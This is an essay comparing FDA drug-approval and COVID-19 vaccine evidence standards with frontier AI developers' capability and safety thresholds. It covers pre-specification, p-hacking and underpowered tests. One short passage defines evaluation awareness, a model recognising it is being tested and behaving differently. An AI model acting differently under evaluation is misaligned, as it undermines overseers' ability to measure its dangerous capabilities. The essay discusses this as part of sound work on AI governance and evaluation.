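# What drug approval and emergency authorization teach about deployment thresholds for frontier AI

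## What is an approval threshold, in medicine and in AI?

An approval threshold is a standard of evidence that a product must meet before its maker may sell or release it. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) standard for medicines. A company may not market a new drug in the United States until the agency has judged, from trials in patients, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have published their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers use these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether they may release it.

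"Threshold" often means different things in medicine and in AI, though people who compare the two fields tend to assume it means the same thing. Much of what medicine can teach AI developers depends on which kind of threshold is meant.

### How a drug reaches the US market

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the American system as approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. FDA can dictate how firms run their trials because firms need the results to win approval.

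The firm that applies for approval is called the sponsor, whether or not it discovered the drug. It tests the substance on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The sponsor submits the results in a new drug application, a very large file that also covers manufacturing. After approval, FDA can still require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

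The central legal standard in this process is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. FDA's latest account of the standard is *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for sponsors. According to the 2019 version of the draft, Congress began requiring proof that a drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe, in 1962. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and be good enough for qualified experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug has the effect stated on its label.

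A "well-controlled" study compares patients who get the new drug with a control group who get a placebo or an existing treatment over the same period, because patients often recover on their own. Investigators assign treatment by chance (randomization), since doctors might otherwise steer their healthier patients towards the new drug. People who know they are taking the drug may also feel or report an improvement that it did not cause, so investigators keep patients, and usually their doctors, from knowing who got which treatment (blinding).

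Investigators also need an endpoint, the outcome a trial measures to decide whether the product works, such as death or infection. They have to pre-specify it, or write it down before anyone involved has seen the results. Even a trial that is designed well may not produce usable evidence. FDA gives the example of a blinded study that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, but in which many patients can tell from the drug's effects that they are taking it. Effort and expectation can change how far they walk, so the study may contribute nothing to the case for approval.

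FDA long read the law's requirement of "substantial evidence" as generally calling for two trials, each convincing on its own. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The June 2026 draft guidance gives that route much more prominence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the change as a shift from the old default to what had been the exception. The standard in the statute has not changed. To approve a drug, FDA must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks, and a more dangerous drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

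### What the numbers mean

Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and 60 recover in the first group and 45 in the second. The gap is 15 percentage points, but chance alone can produce a gap between two groups. The p-value, here about 0.03, is the probability of a gap at least this large if the drug did nothing.

The significance level is the cut-off for that probability, and the sponsor fixes it in advance. It is usually 0.05 when gaps in either direction count, or 0.025 when only gaps in the drug's favour do. This trial therefore passes, but so would one in 40 trials of a drug that has no effect. Such a drug would pass two independent trials only about once in 1,600 attempts, which is the statistical argument for asking for two.

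A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data. In this example, the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to about 29. If the rule is that the drug must do some good, the lower end must be above zero, and the drug passes. If the rule is that the lower end must be at least 5 points, the drug fails on the same data. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same recovery rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 11 to 19 points, and the drug would pass under both rules. A sponsor with a good drug therefore has a reason to pay for a large, careful trial.

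### Quicker routes

Trials that measure deaths or heart attacks can take years, so sponsors sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size or a blood marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A surrogate can support ordinary approval if researchers have validated it as a predictor of benefit. If it is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, FDA can grant accelerated approval and require later confirmatory trials to show that the drug actually benefits patients. These trials are easy to confuse with confirmatory evidence, which supports the results of a single study before approval.

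Emergency use authorization (EUA) is separate from approval. It is temporary, revocable permission to use a medical product in a declared emergency, based on less evidence than approval requires.

### Thresholds for AI models

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes the original principle of its framework as if-then commitments, under which the company adopts stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

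A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This standard is based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

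The other kind of threshold, a safety threshold, is the standard that safeguards or a model's behaviour must meet before release or further use. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test. Too little of it makes the model look weaker than it is. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

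Developers set nearly all of these levels themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks, but regulators have not taken over setting the levels. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, but it designed the risk tiers itself, and several of them closely copy its High and Critical levels.

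The levels can also change. OpenAI was reportedly rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document for OpenAI's newest models, still used the High and Critical levels.

### A bar and a tripwire

A drug must meet an approval threshold before it can be sold. When a model crosses an AI capability threshold, its developer takes on duties and gains nothing. The AI counterpart of the drug threshold is the safety threshold, because a developer must meet it before release.

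| | Drug approval | AI capability threshold | AI safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the drug work, and do its benefits outweigh its risks? | Could the model do, or help someone do, serious harm? | Do the safeguards hold that risk down far enough? |
| Result of reaching it | The sponsor may sell the drug | The developer must add safeguards | The developer may release the model |
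| What the company hopes to show | The drug reaches it | The model falls short of it | The safeguards reach it |
| Who usually decides | A government agency | The developer | The developer |

OpenAI's model Astra met both kinds of threshold, the tripwire and the bar, within a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was the tripwire, and OpenAI responded by tightening its security controls, extending its monitoring and pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It also judged that the safeguards were now good enough for release, which meant Astra had met the bar. Reaching the Critical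 threshold was not like failing a drug trial, because OpenAI still went on to release the model.

The difference matters most for what a company gains from a weak test. If the earlier trial had only 20 people in each group, with 12 recoveries against 9, the recovery rates would still be 60% and 45%, but the confidence interval would stretch from about 16 points worse to 46 points better, and the result would not be significant. A drug sponsor who ran this trial would have wasted its money, because the result would not support approval. But suppose the 40 people were novices attempting a step in making a weapon, and 12 of the 20 with a model's help succeeded, against 9 of the 20 without it. The developer could then report that it found no significant uplift, and the model would be cleared.

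Drug regulators face a version of this problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an old one. In these trials, the sponsor hopes to find little difference between the drugs. The FDA warns that such a result can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did, and that its strength depends on assumptions the trial has not tested.

One remedy is to apply the threshold to the upper end of the interval, so that the developer has to show that the data rule out a dangerous level of uplift. A test of 40 people that could not rule out 46 points of uplift would be insufficient, and the developer would again have a reason to run a larger one. Some companies' statements have moved towards this approach. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic says it has also added safeguards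 in some cases where it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, it says its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to establish that the risk is high.

The companies made these choices against their commercial incentives, so those incentives do not decide everything, but they can still influence decisions. Under the 2025 OpenAI framework, if a model stays below pre-set scores on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree that the tests were hard enough.

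At the safety threshold, the developer's incentive looks much more like a drug sponsor's, since it wants to show that something passes. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the standard there, "sufficiently minimize", is so vague that it would fit any level of dangerous capability. The complaint is fair, although medicine's standard of "substantial evidence" is not a number either. The precision in medicine comes from each trial's analysis plan, where the sponsor commits to an endpoint and a significance level. OpenAI's framework has the beginnings of an equivalent, since the company commits to specifying how it will measure each safeguard and how effective the safeguard must be.

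Medicine also has a regulator, separate from the firm, that decides whether a product can be sold. Carpenter and Ezell argue that firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard for approving a product is probably higher than their own. They add that even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with an agency that will rule on its next product. An AI developer that judges its own safeguards faces neither pressure unless someone outside the company applies it.

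## Why fix the test before seeing the results?

A large trial produces hundreds of results, and some will favour the drug by chance. If a sponsor could choose its endpoint, method of analysis or stopping date after seeing the data, it could make almost any drug look effective, including one that does nothing. Regulators try to prevent this by making sponsors commit to the test in advance. That only helps if somebody enforces the commitment, and the record of enforcement is mixed.

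### How free choice produces false successes

Suppose a drug has no effect, and investigators compare it with a placebo on ten separate outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, and so a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

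1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

An investigator who could report whichever outcome "worked" would have a positive result to report in four out of ten trials of a useless drug. Outcomes in real trials are usually correlated (patients who walk faster also tend to climb stairs faster), so the figure is lower, but still above 5%.

Testing a single outcome repeatedly causes the same problem. If investigators analyse the data five times as patients come in, and stop as soon as they see a significant difference, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. This is lower than for five independent outcomes because each analysis reuses the data from earlier ones.

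| Number of tests, each at 5% | False-positive risk, independent outcomes | False-positive risk, repeated looks at one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |

Even with one outcome and one look, investigators still have to decide whom to count. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 patients recovered on a drug and 45 of 100 on a placebo, with a p-value of about 0.03. Suppose 20 of the patients on the drug stopped taking it because of side effects, and 5 of those 20 recovered anyway. Nobody stopped taking the placebo. If investigators count the 20 as failures, the drug's recovery rate falls to 55% and the p-value rises to about 0.16. If they leave the 20 out, the rate becomes 55 out of 80, or 69%, and the p-value drops to about 0.001. Each method, including the original count, is defensible, so the same trial could fail, pass or pass easily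 depending on which one investigators choose.

*Big little lies*, a catalogue of p-hacking methods, defines the practice as anything a researcher does to make a non-significant p-value significant. Researchers often do this without intending to deceive. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* describes laboratory scientists who collect some data, see a promising trend, and then collect more or remove a few outliers until the result is significant.

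For an AI capability threshold, choosing which test counts after seeing the results leads to the opposite error, because the developer hopes to find nothing. Suppose a model is dangerous, and its developer runs ten independent tests, each with an 80% chance of revealing the danger. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so a developer that could choose afterwards which test counted would usually have grounds to clear the model. This is why it matters that Anthropic has dropped some evaluations it had specified in advance.

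### What sponsors commit to

The sponsor starts by naming a primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial passes or fails. The other outcomes are either secondary ones, which can support the main result, or exploratory ones, which can suggest ideas for later trials.

After naming the outcome, the sponsor still has to decide what to do about the 20 patients who stopped the drug. It does this by defining an estimand, which FDA describes as a precise definition of the treatment effect that matches the trial's clinical question. The idea comes from E9(R1), an addendum to ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics. In the estimand, the sponsor states which patients and treatments it will compare, what it will measure, how it will summarize the difference, and how it will handle events such as stopping the drug.

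A statistical analysis plan then sets out the calculations. Under ICH E9, the sponsor finishes this plan before anyone learns which patients got the drug. FDA wants the plan to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the results. It also wants sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under different assumptions, such as assumptions about what happened to patients who dropped out.

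If several outcomes could each count as a success, the sponsor has to correct for the extra chances of a false positive. FDA finalized its guidance on this in October 2022 (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA finalizes multiple endpoints guidance*). The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-positive limit equally among the outcomes. With ten outcomes, each must meet a 0.5% threshold, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. A real effect is then harder to detect, so the trial needs more patients.

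Another method is to put the outcomes in order and test each one at the full 5%, stopping at the first failure. Outcomes further down the list then can't count as formal successes, however small their p-values. When a drug has to succeed on all of several outcomes, no correction is needed, because extra outcomes only make it harder to pass.

Investigators have good reason to check the results before a trial ends, since they shouldn't keep giving patients a placebo once a drug has clearly worked. But each check adds to the risk of a false positive, so the threshold has to be stricter. With five checks, they can keep the total risk of a false positive at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one. A popular alternative, the O'Brien–Fleming method, is very strict early on and leaves most of the allowed risk for the end, requiring about 0.001 at the second check and 0.04 at the fifth.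 An independent committee usually sees the interim results, while the sponsor and doctors do not. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines planned their interim checks in advance in 2020.

Finally, the sponsor enters the trial and its planned outcome measures in a time-stamped public registry, so that outsiders can compare the plan with the published report. The main American registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which Congress provided for in 1997. Before these practices became common, FDA often saw sponsors adjust the endpoints or analyses of a failed study after unblinding it. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency as calling this "data-dredging" and saying that the adjustments usually seemed plausible.

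### Does committing in advance change the results?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared heart trials from before and after registration became routine. They examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 later trials had. The share showing a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell from 17 of 30 (57%) to 2 of 25 (8%).

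Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so they didn't set a tougher comparison. Nearly all the later trials had industry support, which should have made findings of benefit more likely. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that better routine care had left less for new treatments to improve.

Among the trials in the paper's tables that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of 14 older trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 newer ones. So even if the older trials more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the risk of dying, that wouldn't explain the drop either.

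In this sample, registration starts exactly at the year 2000, so its effect can't be separated from that of everything else that changed around then, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Their more persuasive finding doesn't depend on comparing trials from before and after 2000. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one, so almost half of these trials could have reported a success if investigators had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results.

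Registration doesn't guarantee, however, that researchers will report the outcomes they planned. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. All five journals had endorsed rules that require authors to report every pre-specified outcome and declare any change, but 58 of the trials (87%) broke those rules. Authors correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

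Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs.

The 87% figure sounds worse than it is, because a trial counted if it left out even one secondary outcome, and the team did not judge whether the changes affected anyone's conclusions. An earlier review they cite gives a better idea of the harm. It found discrepancies in primary outcomes in a median of 31% of trials, and in the studies that checked, switching favoured significant results about half the time.

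If sponsors often manipulated failed trials to reach significance, p-values would cluster just below 0.05. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for this cluster in the primary outcomes of Phase II and III drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and found none overall. They did find a jump in the number of results just past the significance threshold in Phase III trials run by small companies. Phase III trials also succeeded more often than Phase II trials. For large companies, almost all of this difference could be explained innocently, by firms dropping drugs that do badly in Phase II. For small companies, part of it remained unexplained. A small company may have only one product, so a failed trial can hurt it much more.

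Evidence from journals is less reassuring, though harder to interpret. *Treatment allocation in ophthalmological randomised-control trials (TAO-RCT)* covers 711 p-values from eye trials published in 2022, and these values clustered around 0.05, 0.001 and 0.0001. This pattern fits p-hacking or selective reporting, but authors also commonly write "p < 0.001" instead of the exact value, which would produce some of the same clusters.

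In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched papers across many fields and concluded that p-hacking is widespread but has a weak effect compared with the real effects scientists measure. They were thinking of reviews that pool many studies, where a small distortion in one study matters little. The same distortion matters more when a single trial decides whether a company may sell a drug.

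### When a plan may change

Sticking to a bad plan can also be a mistake. The rules that Goldacre and colleagues applied allow investigators to change an outcome if they say so and explain why. Goldacre's team added two outcomes at the end of their own study and declared both.

ACTT-1, a US government trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in people hospitalized with COVID-19, legitimately changed its primary endpoint. The original endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, on an eight-step scale. Doctors then learned that the illness could last longer than they had expected, which made a single fixed day seem a poor choice. In March 2020 the trial's statisticians proposed measuring time to recovery instead. Only 72 patients had joined by then, and the statisticians did not know who had received the drug or how anyone had fared. The trial eventually enrolled 1,062 patients, and the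 median time to recovery was 10 days on remdesivir and 15 on placebo. The investigators also reported the original endpoint, and patients on remdesivir did better on that too.

A regulator may also change its mind about a test it has agreed to. FDA and a sponsor can sign a special protocol assessment, an agreement that a trial's design is good enough to support approval. After the trial starts, FDA can withdraw the agreement without the sponsor's consent if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness.

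Amarin had such an agreement for ANCHOR, a trial of its purified fish-oil drug Vascepa. The patients were already taking statins but still had high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Vascepa lowered their triglycerides, as the plan required. Meanwhile, in trials of other companies' drugs in patients on statins, the drugs improved blood fats but failed to prevent heart attacks and deaths. Two of those trials, ACCORD-Lipid and AIM-HIGH, are among the null results that Kaplan and Irvin list. FDA no longer trusted lower triglycerides as a sign of benefit, and it rescinded the agreement in October 2013.

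Amarin had done what it promised and was still refused the wider approval. That was harmful, because sponsors will pay for expensive trials only if they expect FDA to keep its word. But FDA had learned from evidence outside ANCHOR that the endpoint was a poor guide, and it would have had the same reason to refuse whatever ANCHOR had found. Amarin later ran a larger trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and other events, found about a quarter fewer of them among patients taking Vascepa, and won the wider approval in 2019.

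### Elevidys: a failed test and a wider approval

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease, mostly affecting boys, in which the muscles lack a protective protein called dystrophin. Elevidys, a gene therapy from the company Sarepta, makes the muscles produce a shortened version, micro-dystrophin. In June 2023 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for children aged 4 and 5 who could still walk, because treated patients produced micro-dystrophin. BioPharma Dive reported that Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled agency reviewers to approve it.

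A trial called EMBARK was supposed to confirm the benefit. According to an FDA memo, the plan was to compare 60 patients on Elevidys with 60 on placebo. The primary endpoint was the change over 52 weeks in a score, out of 34, for everyday movements such as standing and running. Treated boys gained 2.6 points and boys on placebo gained 1.9. The difference was 0.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.7 and a p-value of 0.24, so EMBARK missed its primary endpoint.

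Marks accepted that the trial had failed, but he found the other results "compelling", according to *Top FDA official overrules staff to approve gene therapy that failed trial* (2024). An FDA memo lists several of them. Walking speed over ten metres improved by 0.17 metres per second, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.27. Creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle, fell by about 5,100 units per litre in treated boys and 800 in the others.

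MedCity News reported that FDA's reviewers studied the same data and concluded that they did not provide substantial evidence for walking patients of any age. One senior official, Lola Fashoyin-Aje, would have recommended another well-controlled trial.

Marks overruled them again. On June 20, 2024, FDA gave Elevidys traditional approval for patients aged 4 and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The randomized trials had included only patients who could walk.

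Some facts support Marks's decision. The disease is fatal, families had few alternatives, and a trial of this size can miss a real benefit. EMBARK's confidence interval included gains of more than a point and a half, so the trial did not show that Elevidys was useless. The differences on the timed tests were also in the same direction.

But these were the results that looked best after the main test had failed, which is what pre-specification exists to guard against. The timed tests overlap a lot, so they count for less than several independent successes would. At most, the results were a good reason to run the trial that Fashoyin-Aje wanted, and they gave no support for treating patients who couldn't walk.

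FDA can be flexible and still fix the test before seeing the results. In its 2026 draft guidance, FDA says it may accept a looser significance level for some serious or rare diseases, but the sponsor should justify the level and agree on it with the agency in advance. The EMBARK trial would have failed even at double the usual significance level.

In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying it for such patients in June and, at FDA's request, briefly paused all US shipments in July. That November, FDA restricted the approval to patients who can walk and added its most prominent safety warning. The restriction removed the part of the 2024 expansion that had no evidence from a randomized trial. By July 2026 sales were falling, Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years, and the company was replacing its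 chief executive, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

The FDA has not been lenient with every Duchenne treatment. In November 2026, it rejected a Capricor cell therapy for the second time and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

### Is one trial now enough?

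In February 2026, two FDA leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough to approve a new product. A "pivotal" trial is one that a sponsor relies on for approval. Both men have since left their posts, but the June guidance, which is still a draft, supports the same approach. FDA can still ask for a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has serious weaknesses.

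The policy changes practice less than the announcement suggests. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were already most often based on one study. Analysts at the bank RBC called the policy "more evolution than revolution", according to BioSpace's *It's Official*.

Prasad and Makary accept that an inert substance is much less likely to pass two trials than one, but they argue that companies no longer test inert substances. Scientists now understand how most drugs work before a large trial begins, and a second trial adds years and costs perhaps $30 million to $150 million. They also point out that a second trial won't fix a bad design. If the comparison is unfair or the sponsor wrote the statistical plan after seeing the data, even four trials can mislead.

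Whether one trial is enough depends largely on how many drugs entering these trials actually work. Suppose sponsors test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. Each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a one-in-40 chance of passing a useless drug. One trial per drug would pass 90 good drugs and about 23 useless ones, so one approval in five would be a mistake. Two trials would pass 81 good drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would pass 450 good drugs and about 13 useless ones, and fewer than 3% of approvals would be mistakes. Under the draft guidance, FDA may therefore demand a stricter significance level from a single trial when earlier evidence for the drug is weak.

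Elevidys weakens the case for relying on biological evidence instead of a second trial. Its mechanism was plausible and patients produced the protein, but the trial did not show that they moved better. FDA's reviewers thought the protein's shortened form might be part of the reason.

Steven Grossman, who runs a regulatory consulting firm, said the policy "appears to undermine" FDA's commitment to patients. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials also questioned how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

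The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but it wants them to be "exceptionally compelling", with statistical evidence considerably stronger than the usual 5% level. In September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The column adds that a sponsor with only one trial has no other trial to rely on if something goes wrong. If each trial has a 4% chance of serious damage from a supply or conduct failure, a sponsor running two independent trials has a 0.16% chance of losing both, compared with a 4% chance of losing a single trial.

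## How was the bar for COVID-19 vaccines set, and did it hold?

On June 30, 2020, FDA told vaccine makers that it expected a COVID-19 vaccine to show an estimated efficacy of at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech began their large trial four weeks later, and nobody saw a result from it until November. FDA reprinted the guidance that October in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing document for its outside vaccine advisers.

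FDA's decision to name a figure was unusual and appeared to set a precedent, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine guidance, setting 50% effectiveness threshold* that the agency saw no surrogate endpoint, such as an antibody level, that was reasonably likely to predict protection. Vaccine makers would therefore have to count people who caught the virus or fell ill with it.

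### What the two numbers require

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease compared with a placebo. If the two groups are the same size, it is one minus the ratio of cases in the vaccinated group to cases in the placebo group, so 50 cases against 100 gives an efficacy of 50%.

If *a* is the number of cases among the vaccinated and *b* the number on placebo, a standard approximation for the lower end of the confidence interval is:

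1 − (a/b) × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

| Cases, vaccinated | Cases, placebo | Estimated efficacy | Lower end of 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 14.5% | Fails |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 29.8% | On the line |
| 60 | 120 | 50% | 31.8% | Passes |
| 550 | 1,000 | 45% | 39.0% | Fails |

The trial with 60 cases has the same estimate as the trial with 180, but it fails because its data are compatible with a vaccine that prevents only one case in seven. The last trial fails because its best estimate of the vaccine's efficacy is too low, even though its data leave little doubt that the vaccine does some good.

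A result of 50 cases against 100 is so close to the 30% line that whether it passes depends on the method of calculation. The formula above puts the lower end at 29.8%, so the result narrowly fails. *COVID-19 vaccine trials should seek worthwhile efficacy* (Krause, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) uses the same case counts as an example of a result that "just excludes" 30%. Figures in *COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Fleming, Krause and colleagues, 2021) put the lower end at about 30.3% for 150 cases and 50% efficacy. The analysis plan therefore has to specify the formula too.

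FDA applied the same criterion to interim analyses, so a maker that wanted to stop early needed a higher efficacy estimate. A trial of several vaccines planned by the World Health Organization (WHO) illustrates this. Success at about 40 placebo cases required 10 or fewer cases in the vaccinated group, which means an efficacy of at least 75%. At 70 placebo cases the limit was 30, and at 100 it was 50.

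### Why 50%?

FDA did not derive the 50% figure from a formula. "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No," Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, said the following week (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). The figure was what the agency could tolerate. Marks explained that if the bar were much below 50%, the lower end of the confidence interval would include vaccines that did very little. If FDA held out for 70% or 80%, he said, the virus might have infected most people before a vaccine arrived.

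*Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020), a presentation by an FDA official, gave three reasons to refuse a weak vaccine even when thousands of people were dying and there was no alternative. Vaccinated people might feel safe and stop taking precautions. A weak vaccine could also interfere with testing better ones, since investigators might no longer be able to give volunteers a placebo. And it could lead to "bio-creep", in which each new vaccine has to be only about as good as the last.

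Bio-creep follows from the way investigators compare a new vaccine with an existing one. Under the June guidance, a new vaccine could pass such a comparison if the data ruled out a 10% increase in cases over the old one. Suppose the first vaccine is 50% effective, so that vaccinated people have half as many cases as people on placebo. In the worst case, each new vaccine allows 10% more cases than the one before it, so the second is 45% effective, the third 39.5%, and the fifth about 27%. If the first vaccine were only 20% effective, the fourth could be worse than a placebo.

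Outdated efficacy estimates can make the slippage worse. Fleming and colleagues imagine an established vaccine that was 95% effective over two months but is 88% effective over the six months of a new trial. If investigators still assumed 95%, they would calculate that a new vaccine was 71% effective when its true efficacy was 30%.

Having more vaccines in development raised the risk that a weak one would pass by chance, just as measuring more outcomes does within a single trial. A vaccine that prevents only 15% of cases, in a trial that collects 150 cases, has roughly a one-in-seven chance of passing a test for any efficacy above zero. If ten such vaccines entered trials, there would be about a four-in-five chance that at least one passed. Under FDA's criterion, each would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

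Other experts gave higher figures, mostly because they were modelling what it would take to end the epidemic. *Epidemiological Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination*, a 2020 study, found that a vaccine that prevented at least 70% of infections could eliminate the virus. *Modelling optimal vaccination strategy for SARS-CoV-2 in the UK* found that the only plausible way to prevent a resurgence without other measures was to vaccinate 70% of the whole population with a vaccine that was more than 80% effective. WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said a vaccine would ideally be at least 70% effective but that 50% would be acceptable in the pandemic, according to the trade publication Regulatory Focus.

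The British result is easy to check. The modellers assumed that each infected person would infect 2.3 others, so an epidemic shrinks only if vaccination blocks more than 1 − 1/2.3, or about 57%, of those infections. Giving 70% of the population a vaccine with 80% efficacy blocks 56%, which is almost enough. A vaccine with 50% efficacy would not be enough even if everyone received it.

Marks accepted this. He thought eradicating the virus would probably take a vaccine about 70% effective, given to at least 70% of people. But a vaccine that cannot end an epidemic may still be well worth having. In the 2020 model, a vaccine with 50% efficacy averted one death for every 65 people vaccinated. FDA's figure was the minimum it would accept, while the modellers' figures were closer to what everyone hoped for.

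Some critics were less concerned with the percentage than with what the trials counted. FDA let makers use any laboratory-confirmed case as the primary endpoint, so a cough and a positive test were enough. Doshi (2020) argued to FDA's advisers that final trials should establish whether a vaccine prevents severe illness, hospitalization and death. This was a good point, since a vaccine might prevent mild illness but do less for the people most likely to die. But severe cases take longer to accumulate. If one case in 20 becomes severe, a trial needs 3,000 cases to collect 150 severe ones. According to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review of the trials, the makers chose the more common outcome for this reason. FDA also asked them to track severe cases, but did not require a formal test of whether the vaccines prevented them.

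### Two months of follow-up

The June criterion covered efficacy. Over the summer, FDA also decided how long makers should watch for side effects before asking for an EUA. It settled on a median of two months after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to be followed for that long. Fink explained that the rare immune reactions plausibly linked to past vaccines had generally begun within six weeks. FDA also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine was not making the disease worse.

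Because the two doses were given weeks apart, the rule made authorization before the November 3 presidential election very unlikely. President Trump had repeatedly suggested a vaccine would be ready by then. According to Zimmer and Weiland (2020) of the *New York Times*, FDA sent the formal guidance to the White House for clearance on September 21, and it stalled there for two weeks. Trump publicly called the guidance "a political move." A senior official told AP that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement.

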